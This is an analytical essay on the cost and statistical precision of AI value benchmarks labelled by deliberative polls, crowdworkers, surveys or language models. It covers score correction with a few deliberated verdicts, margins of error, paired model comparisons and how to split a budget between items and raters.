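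A benchmark that records each group's opinion separately needs deliberation more, because deliberation can change one group's opinion more than the overall result. Support for the tuition proposal fell by only 4 points overall but by 11 among Democrats. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell by 15 points overall and by about twice that among Republicans. Stanford News reports that the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals the organisers classed as extremely polarised, and that 19 of those shifts were statistically significant.

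People can also change their minds without changing the average. Goyal and colleagues studied deliberators and control groups at Meta's 2022 forum and its 2023 forum, which covered chatbot behaviour. They ranked people from most opposed to most supportive on each question, then measured how much the order had changed by the second survey. The order changed more among deliberators than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

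That shows deliberation affected people, but it doesn't measure the gap. If one person moves from 3 to 7 and another from 7 to 3, their order changes but the average label stays the same. In 2022, the spread of opinion also widened on 28 questions among deliberators and on two in the control group, so a benchmark that records how divided people are could need deliberation even when the average stays the same.

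### Correcting a benchmark score with a few verdicts

A benchmark maker can combine cheap labels with a few deliberated verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method for correcting an average computed from cheap but possibly biased data. For a benchmark, it works like this:

Corrected score = (average cheap score on N items) − (average of cheap score minus deliberated score on n other items)

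The tested model's cheap score on an item is 1 if it matches the cheap label and 0 if it doesn't. The deliberated score uses the verdict instead. The second term estimates how much the cheap labels flatter or penalise the model, and subtracting it removes that bias. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected score plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the difference/n + variance of the cheap score/N)

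Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. Crowdworkers label all of them at $37 each, and deliberators judge a random sample of 100 at $3,350 each. The tested model matches the crowd's label on 80% of items, both in the full set and in the sample. In the sample, it matches only the crowd's label on ten items and only the deliberators' on two. Its score against the crowd's labels is therefore too high by (10 − 2)/100, or 8 points, and its corrected score is 72%.

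The table compares this with other ways of spending the money. The agreement figures are invented and the rest is arithmetic.

| Labels | Estimated score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crowd labels, uncorrected | 80% ± 2.5 points | $37,000 |
| 100 verdicts alone | 72% ± 8.8 points | $335,000 |
| 1,000 crowd labels, corrected with 100 verdicts | 72% ± 7.1 points | $372,000 |
| 154 verdicts alone | 72% ± 7.1 points | $516,000 |

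The correction saves $144,000 compared with buying enough verdicts to reach the same precision. The uncorrected crowd score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain 72%. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem when they used a cheap language model to score other models' answers. The 95% intervals from the uncorrected scores contained the right value in none of 50 trials.

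The correction can also make the estimate less precise. If 20 of the 100 scores had differed instead of 12, with the same 8-point bias, the corrected interval would have been slightly wider than the one from verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weighting narrows the margin from 7.1 to 6.6 points.

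The method corrects the average score but not the individual labels. Anyone who looks up the romance item will still find the crowd's answer unless that item was among the 100. The method also assumes that every verdict is correct, which is optimistic for close items. If 55% of people would support a proposal after deliberating, a 48-person verdict with a standard error of 8.4 points would show a majority against it more than a quarter of the time.

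But the verdicts can be reused. Each one applies to an item rather than to a particular model's answer, so the same 100 verdicts can correct the scores of every model tested on the benchmark. With ten models, the $335,000 comes to $33,500 per model.

### Why the saving is limited

Buying more cheap labels can't replace most of the verdicts. In the example, 86% of the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from having only 100 verdicts. With the simple correction, even unlimited free crowd labels would reduce the margin only from 7.1 points to 6.6.

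*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a more general limit for random samples of items that a model either passes or fails. If the cheap scores agree with the true scores no more often than the tested model gets items right, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

How much cheap labels can help depends on the correlation r between cheap and true scores. Adding them can make each true label worth at most 1/(1 − r²) true labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues show that r² can't exceed one half when the cheap labels are wrong at least as often as the model being evaluated, so the factor is at most two. A good model fails few items, so with labels this error-prone, it is hard to tell from a failing cheap score whether the model or the label was wrong.

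The condition doesn't hold in the example, where the cheap and deliberated scores agree on 88% of items and the model's corrected score is 72%. Even so, r² is about 0.48, which limits the saving to a factor of 1.9. A bigger saving needs cheap labels that are much more reliable than the tested model's. If they contain half as many mistakes, the limit rises to a factor of four.

Dorner and colleagues made the argument about language models that judge other models, but they point out that it also applies to crowdworkers. In their experiments, the factor exceeded two only when the judge was stronger than the tested model. They note that earlier studies rarely found gains above 50%.

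Landesberg and Narayan's method used costly labels for only 5% of prompts and put pairs of models in the right order 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of buying a costly label for every answer. But getting the order right is easier than estimating each score to the same precision. The costly labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the result provides little evidence about how well a cheap label can stand in for a deliberated one.

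They also found that a correction measured on one model worked for three others but failed for a fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful. A benchmark maker can avoid this problem by recalculating the correction for each model, which costs almost nothing once the verdicts exist.

### How many items should deliberators judge?

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best share of items to send to the more expensive source:

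Share = √(cheap price/costly price × D/(V − D))

Cheap labels aren't worth using if the average squared difference between the cheap and costly scores (D) is nearly as large as the variance of the costly score (V), or larger. In that case, every item should go to the costly source.

In the example, D is 0.12 and V is about 0.20, so the best share is about 13%. For the same $372,000, a benchmark maker could buy about 800 scenarios with 102 verdicts instead of 1,000 scenarios with 100. The margin of error hardly changes, so the exact share matters little.

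The share of items that deliberators should judge falls quickly as the cheap label gets cheaper. If a language model's 0.7-cent labels were as accurate as the crowd's, deliberators should judge only one item in 570. Getting 100 deliberated verdicts would then require 57,000 items. If we include the cost of writing the items, at $10 each, the best share rises to about one in 15.

Deliberators can also judge a larger share of the difficult items, as long as the calculation gives each of those verdicts less weight to compensate. An item's chance of going to deliberators should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If the crowd's score is wrong on 2% of items on familiar topics and 22% of items on unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar item should be about 3.3 times as likely to go to deliberators.

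The researcher has to guess in advance which items those are. Disagreement among crowdworkers is an unreliable signal, as the Finnish fuel-price proposal showed. Unfamiliarity may be a better one. Two of the largest shifts in Texas were on baby bonds and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which many voters had probably never thought about. A survey could test this cheaply by counting how many people choose "no opinion".

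*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to several sources with different prices. The method relies on the cheapest sources when the budget is small and moves towards more expensive, more accurate ones as the budget grows. It outperformed earlier methods in three tests of language model evaluation. A value benchmark could use it to combine model labels, crowdwork and surveys with a small set of verdicts.

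### If undeliberated opinion is the target

Deliberation adds nothing when a benchmark maker does not aim to measure considered judgments. Most people who use a chatbot, for example, will never read a briefing about it. A company that wants to know whether they will find the chatbot's behaviour acceptable needs their present opinion, which a survey measures directly.

When a label is meant to measure present opinion, any shift caused by discussion counts as error in the deliberated verdict. If discussion would move opinion by 11 points, the median in Helena's summary, a 48-person verdict would typically miss present opinion by about 14 points, compared with 5 for a representative survey of 100 people.

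A considered judgment is also open to a democratic objection, because almost nobody outside the event holds it and it depends partly on who wrote the briefing and who spoke up in each room. It may not last, either. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that America in One Room's participants were more likely to moderate their attitudes in the short run, and one of its discussion questions asks why they "ultimately went back to their old views". If they did, the event was an expensive way to record a temporary opinion.

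Fishkin and colleagues argue that people have little reason to study an issue when they have one voice among millions. People's first answers may therefore reflect inattention, and a benchmark built on them would reward a model for reproducing the public's oversights.

The control groups at Meta's forums give this some support. When their members answered the same questions again without any briefing, two people picked at random kept their original order relative to each other only about 65% of the time in 2022 and 69% in 2023, where chance would give 50%. The figures for deliberators were only about three points lower. Many first answers are evidently unstable, but unstable individual answers can still produce a stable average, and many benchmarks record only the average.

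The right target depends on what the benchmark maker wants the score to measure. A company deciding how its chatbot should handle romance next month could reasonably use a survey. A company writing rules for people who haven't yet considered what it's like to depend on a chatbot has a better reason to pay for deliberation. A deliberative poll provides both labels because participants are surveyed before and after they deliberate.

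## How large a benchmark can each method afford?

With $1 million, a benchmark maker could buy about 330 deliberated verdicts at the middle estimate for online deliberation, or 27,000 crowdworker labels, each based on 100 ratings. A thousand deliberated verdicts would cost about $2.9 million, and no single cost reduction would bring that below $1 million. But many comparisons don't need a thousand items, because a few hundred can be enough to tell two models apart.

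### What each budget buys

The table below gives the earlier estimates in 2026 US dollars. All the underlying prices were already in dollars, and most date from 2023 or later, so adjusting for inflation would change little except in the high estimates for deliberation. There, the hourly cost of an in-person event rests partly on America in One Room in 2019, and the briefing cost on AHRQ's 2012 budget. Assuming US prices have risen by about 30% since 2019 and 45% since 2012, the hourly cost rises from $400 to $520 and the cost of a page of briefing from $10,500 to about $15,200.

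| Method and estimate | Judgments per item | Cost per item | Items for $10,000 | Items for $100,000 | Items for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person deliberation, low | 48 | $1,520 | 6 | 65 | 657 |
| In-person deliberation, high | 48 | $120,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Online deliberation, low | 48 | $650 | 0 | 178 | 2,182 |
| Online deliberation, middle | 48 | $3,350 | 0 | 17 | 333 |
| Online deliberation, high | 48 | $20,400 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
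| Brief crowd discussion, low | 4 | $11 | 937 | 9,375 | 93,750 |
| Brief crowd discussion, high | 48 | $218 | 45 | 458 | 4,587 |
| Survey, opt-in panel, one-line item | 100 | $18 | 571 | 5,714 | 57,142 |
| Survey, probability panel, one-minute scenario | 100 | $257 | 26 | 372 | 3,972 |
| Crowdwork, low | 3 | $1.11 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| Crowdwork, high | 100 | $37 | 270 | 2,700 | 27,000 |
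| Model label, one short answer | 1 | $0.007 | 728,000 | 13.6 million | 142 million |
| Model label, five answers with long reasoning | 5 | $3.73 | 1,369 | 25,500 | 267,000 |

For online deliberation, the cost per item is calculated for 100 items, but the last three columns subtract the fixed cost from the budget first. That fixed cost is $20,000, $50,000 or $100,000, so a $10,000 budget covers no items. The model rows subtract $4,900 for writing a prompt and having people label a validation set.

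In practice, $10,000 is unlikely to buy the six in-person verdicts. They would require 48 people for just under two hours at $100 per person per hour, and short meetings usually cost much more per hour.

The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic too. At $10 to write each item, $1 million would pay for at most 100,000 items, even if the labels were free. The 2,182 items in the low online estimate would require about 21,000 participants, and $20,000 would not pay for the staff to look after that many people.

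The crowd discussion rows use the $2 per judgment from *Judgment Sieve* plus Prolific's academic fee. The high row also includes pay for an operator to match workers with partners. *DEBATE* (2025) provides a rough check on this range. It recruited 2,832 Americans at $10 an hour to discuss 107 controversial topics online in groups of four, or about 26 people per topic. If we assume each session took half an hour, pay and the same fee would come to about $176 per topic.

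### How many items does a benchmark need?

A model's score depends partly on which items the benchmark happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The 95% margin of error is then:

Margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

When a model agrees with the labels on about half the items, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points with 47 items, the number in America in One Room. It falls to about 10 points with 100 items, 3 with 1,000, and 1 with 10,000.

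Extra precision therefore gets expensive quickly. At the middle online estimate, expanding a benchmark from 100 items to 1,000 costs another $2.6 million and narrows the margin of error by seven points. Expanding it again to 10,000 costs a further $26 million and narrows the margin by two more points.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same subject. Miller recalculated the standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, accounting for the repetition nearly doubled the standard error.

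A deliberated benchmark is particularly likely to have this problem, because the easiest way to save money is to write one briefing for several related items.

The margin of error also doesn't account for bias in the choice of items. If the makers of a benchmark mostly write about subjects that interest AI researchers, adding more such items will make the results more precise only for those subjects.

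### Comparing two models

Most people who use a benchmark want to know which model does better. Suppose one model agrees with 80% of the labels and another with 85%, and a researcher tests each on separate items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs this many items for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 900

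That is 1,800 labels in total. Testing both models on the same items halves the number, because each label is used for both models. It usually reduces the number further, because some items are hard for both models, and if the models were tested on separate items, one might do worse only because it got more of the hard ones. With shared items, the researcher can compare the models item by item, and the difference is zero wherever both are right or both are wrong.

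For example, about 460 shared items would be enough if the better model alone agrees with the label on 10% of items, the other model alone on 5%, and they score the same on the rest. At the middle online estimate, those items would cost $1.4 million, compared with $5.2 million for 1,800 separate ones. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the researcher would still need about 900 shared items.

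*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, because they give a more powerful test from the same data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which pairing made the analysis several times more powerful.

With the 333 verdicts that $1 million buys, a researcher could reliably detect a gap of about 6 points under the same assumptions. That is enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one, but probably not to tell two leading models apart. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap. With yes-or-no scores and models that differ on 15% of items, as above, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,300 items.

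Published rankings often don't account for these limits. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

#### Repeating the test costs less than adding items

Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the noise in a model's score. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 items, collecting ten answers per item from each model instead of one lowers the smallest gap a researcher can reliably detect between their scores from 13.2 points to 7.5.

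Getting the same improvement by adding new items would take about 411 more items, which would cost $1.2 million at the middle online estimate. The extra runs would take 3,564 model calls, which would cost about $25 at 0.7 cents each, or $2,700 with long reasoning from GPT-6 Astra.

This example assumes that both models' answers vary a lot from run to run. Repeated runs don't help if a model gives the same answer every time. But when a label costs thousands of dollars, it makes sense to run the tested model more than once before buying another label.

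### How large are existing value benchmarks?

Hewitt and colleagues' set of 65 proposals is the closest benchmark to a deliberated one. Its human answers come from four deliberative polls between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 American participants. Other organisations had already paid for those events. Buying 65 new verdicts, each from 48 people, would cost about $235,000 at the middle online estimate.

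Other recent benchmarks use cheaper human answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Prolific workers rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how closely 520 replies to everyday questions matched their own thoughts. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) uses 1,000 Russian texts. Two language models agreed on the main value in each text, and two people then independently chose a value as a check.

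The last column below shows the margin of error if the benchmark reported an agreement rate near 50% and its items were independent.

| Source | Items | People per item | Source of labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | 65 | 393–962 | Deliberative polls | 12 points |
| *DEBATE* | 107 | About 26 | Brief online discussion | 9 points |
| Li and colleagues | 150 | 100 | Crowdworkers | 8 points |
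| Han and colleagues | 520 | 46 on average | Crowdworkers | 4 points |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | 1,000 | 2 | Two models, checked by people | 3 points |
| Sorensen and colleagues | 31,000 | 3, for a tenth of the items | GPT-4, partly checked by crowdworkers | 0.6 points |

A deliberated benchmark of 1,000 items would be far larger than the ones with many human answers per item, and about as large as the Russian set. *LKValues* (2026), which covers Sri Lankan values, also has 1,000 items. A language model generated 509 of them, and Sri Lankan students validated the benchmark. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much smaller benchmark, OP-Bench, which compares models' responses with people's written opinions on 60 questions.

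Some of these sets hold less information than their size suggests. Han and colleagues' 520 items, for example, are five replies to each of 104 questions. If a model tends to do well or badly on all five replies to the same question, the margin of error could be as wide as 10 points.

Researchers can also choose the items in a small benchmark carefully. Li and colleagues generated 62,612 candidate requests and used an algorithm to select 150 that covered a wide range of topics and included many borderline cases. People disagreed most about requests of moderate or fairly high harm, so this is a good use of 15,000 ratings. But because the selection favors difficult cases, a model's score doesn't show how well it agrees with people in ordinary use.

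#### Are the large sets worth more?

A larger benchmark has a narrower margin of error, but that margin doesn't include mistakes in the labels. Han and colleagues took texts from two earlier datasets, one labelled by people and the other with the help of a language model. They asked new participants how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and compared the answers with the participants' scores on a standard values questionnaire. The original labels matched the results for only 5% of the items in the human-labelled dataset and 10% in the model-assisted one.

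The Russian set looks much better. At least one of the two people agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts, and both agreed for 61%. But they only had to recognise a value, not hold it, so their agreement is weak evidence for model labels meant to show people's own values.

### More items or more raters?

A benchmark maker who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 items, or have 100 people rate each of ten items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to find out which is better.

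The researchers began with real datasets in which several people had rated each item, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. They used it to generate answers for simulated people and for two simulated AI models. Model A answered exactly as the people did, and model B's answers included random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could show A was better, allowing up to 500 per item.

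The best design depended on how the models were scored. The table gives results for a noise level of 30%. "Majority answer" checks whether a model's most common answer matches the people's. "Spread of answers" compares the full percentages, such as 60% yes and 40% no. The numbers of items were calculated.

| Data | Best design for the majority answer | Best design for the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
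| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 rating | About 8 items × 120 ratings |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 items × 1 rating | About 6 items × 80 ratings |
| Offensive texts, rated in 21 countries | 1,250 items × 2 ratings | About 7 items × 140 ratings |

A benchmark that records only the majority answer should usually have many items, while one that records how divided people are should have many raters. Benchmarks that recorded division also needed fewer ratings in total, 500 to 1,000 compared with 1,000 to 2,500 for those that recorded only the majority answer.

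Eight items are still too few for a real value benchmark. The design works in the simulation because model B has the same amount of noise on every item, so any small set of items will reveal it. A real model's judgments might match people's on lying but differ on euthanasia, and eight items could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of error or test their results on newly collected ratings, which their lab could not afford.

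Other studies fit the same pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget. The first study compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from dozens of ratings per document.

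Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

#### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treated each item's ratings as independent of every other item's. In practice, one person usually rates many items, so an unusual group of raters can skew a whole batch of labels.

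In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured this effect with toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Telling the two models apart by majority answer took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its own raters. Other ways of scoring the models needed two to five times as many ratings.

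Deliberation has the same structure, because each participant in the middle online estimate judges eight items. Organisers could reduce the problem by giving every room a different mix of items, so that no two items have the same 48 judges. This would make it harder to hold a joint session with experts, because the rooms would no longer discuss the same subjects.

#### Why deliberation favours more raters

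The simulations assume that adding an item costs nothing beyond its ratings. That is nearly true of crowdwork, where halving the number of raters per item lets a researcher label twice as many items.

In the middle online estimate, the briefing for each item costs $1,800 and each judgment adds about $22, so it makes sense to have many people use each briefing. If a benchmark maker with $1 million halves the number of people per item from 48 to 24, the number of items rises only from 333 to 408. The margin of error on a model's score narrows by about half a point, but the standard error of each verdict on an evenly split item grows from 7 points to 10, even before allowing for people in the same room influencing one another.

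### Could 1,000 deliberated items cost less than $1 million?

At the middle estimate for online deliberation, a 1,000-item benchmark costs $2.9 million. This assumes that 48 participants discuss each item for half an hour, that each item has its own briefing, and that each participant judges eight items. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total for 1,000 items | What the benchmark loses |
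|---|---|---|
| No change | $2.90 million | |
| 20 items per participant instead of 8 | $2.64 million | Attention, since each person now deliberates for ten hours |
| 12 minutes per item instead of 30 | $2.53 million | Time for most people to speak more than once |
| 24 people per item instead of 48 | $2.37 million | Precision and variety of opinion in each verdict |
| One $1,800 briefing for every five items | $1.46 million | Variety of subjects |
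| A $200 briefing for each item | $1.30 million | Most of the research and checking |
| No spending on briefings | $1.10 million | Balanced information, and so any claim to be a deliberated verdict |

None of these changes is enough alone. Even if the briefings were free, recruiting and paying 6,000 people for four hours each would cost slightly more than $1 million.

Combining two changes can do it. If five items share a briefing and 24 people judge each item, the total falls to $934,000. If five items share a briefing and each item gets 12 minutes, participants can judge 20 items in the same four hours, and the total falls to $829,000.

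These totals can be checked against the hourly costs of real events. Few events cost less than $100 per participant-hour, and at that rate $1 million buys 10,000 hours, or ten per item. The 24-person version uses 12 hours per item, so it would cost $1.2 million. The 12-minute version uses 9.6 hours per item and would cost $960,000, which leaves only $40,000 for mistakes.

Organisers could therefore produce a 1,000-item benchmark for about $1 million if they run a cheap event and allow only twelve minutes per item. America in One Room moved at close to that pace, which is probably reasonable only for items that share a subject.

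Sharing briefings also makes the items less independent. If the model's scores on items about the same subject had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 items would give as much information as about 556 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4.2 points instead of 3.1. But with a separate briefing for every item, the same $829,000 would buy only about 350 items, so sharing is the better choice unless the correlation is above about 0.46.

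A benchmark maker who thinks each item deserves half an hour and its own briefing should buy 333 items instead. For a result near 50%, the margin of error would be 5.4 points, but the labels would come much closer to what people think after thorough discussion. Adding cheaper labels, corrected with these verdicts, could narrow the margin somewhat. I would choose the smaller set for a benchmark that covers many subjects, and the larger one for a single subject such as chatbot behaviour, where shared briefings do the least harm.
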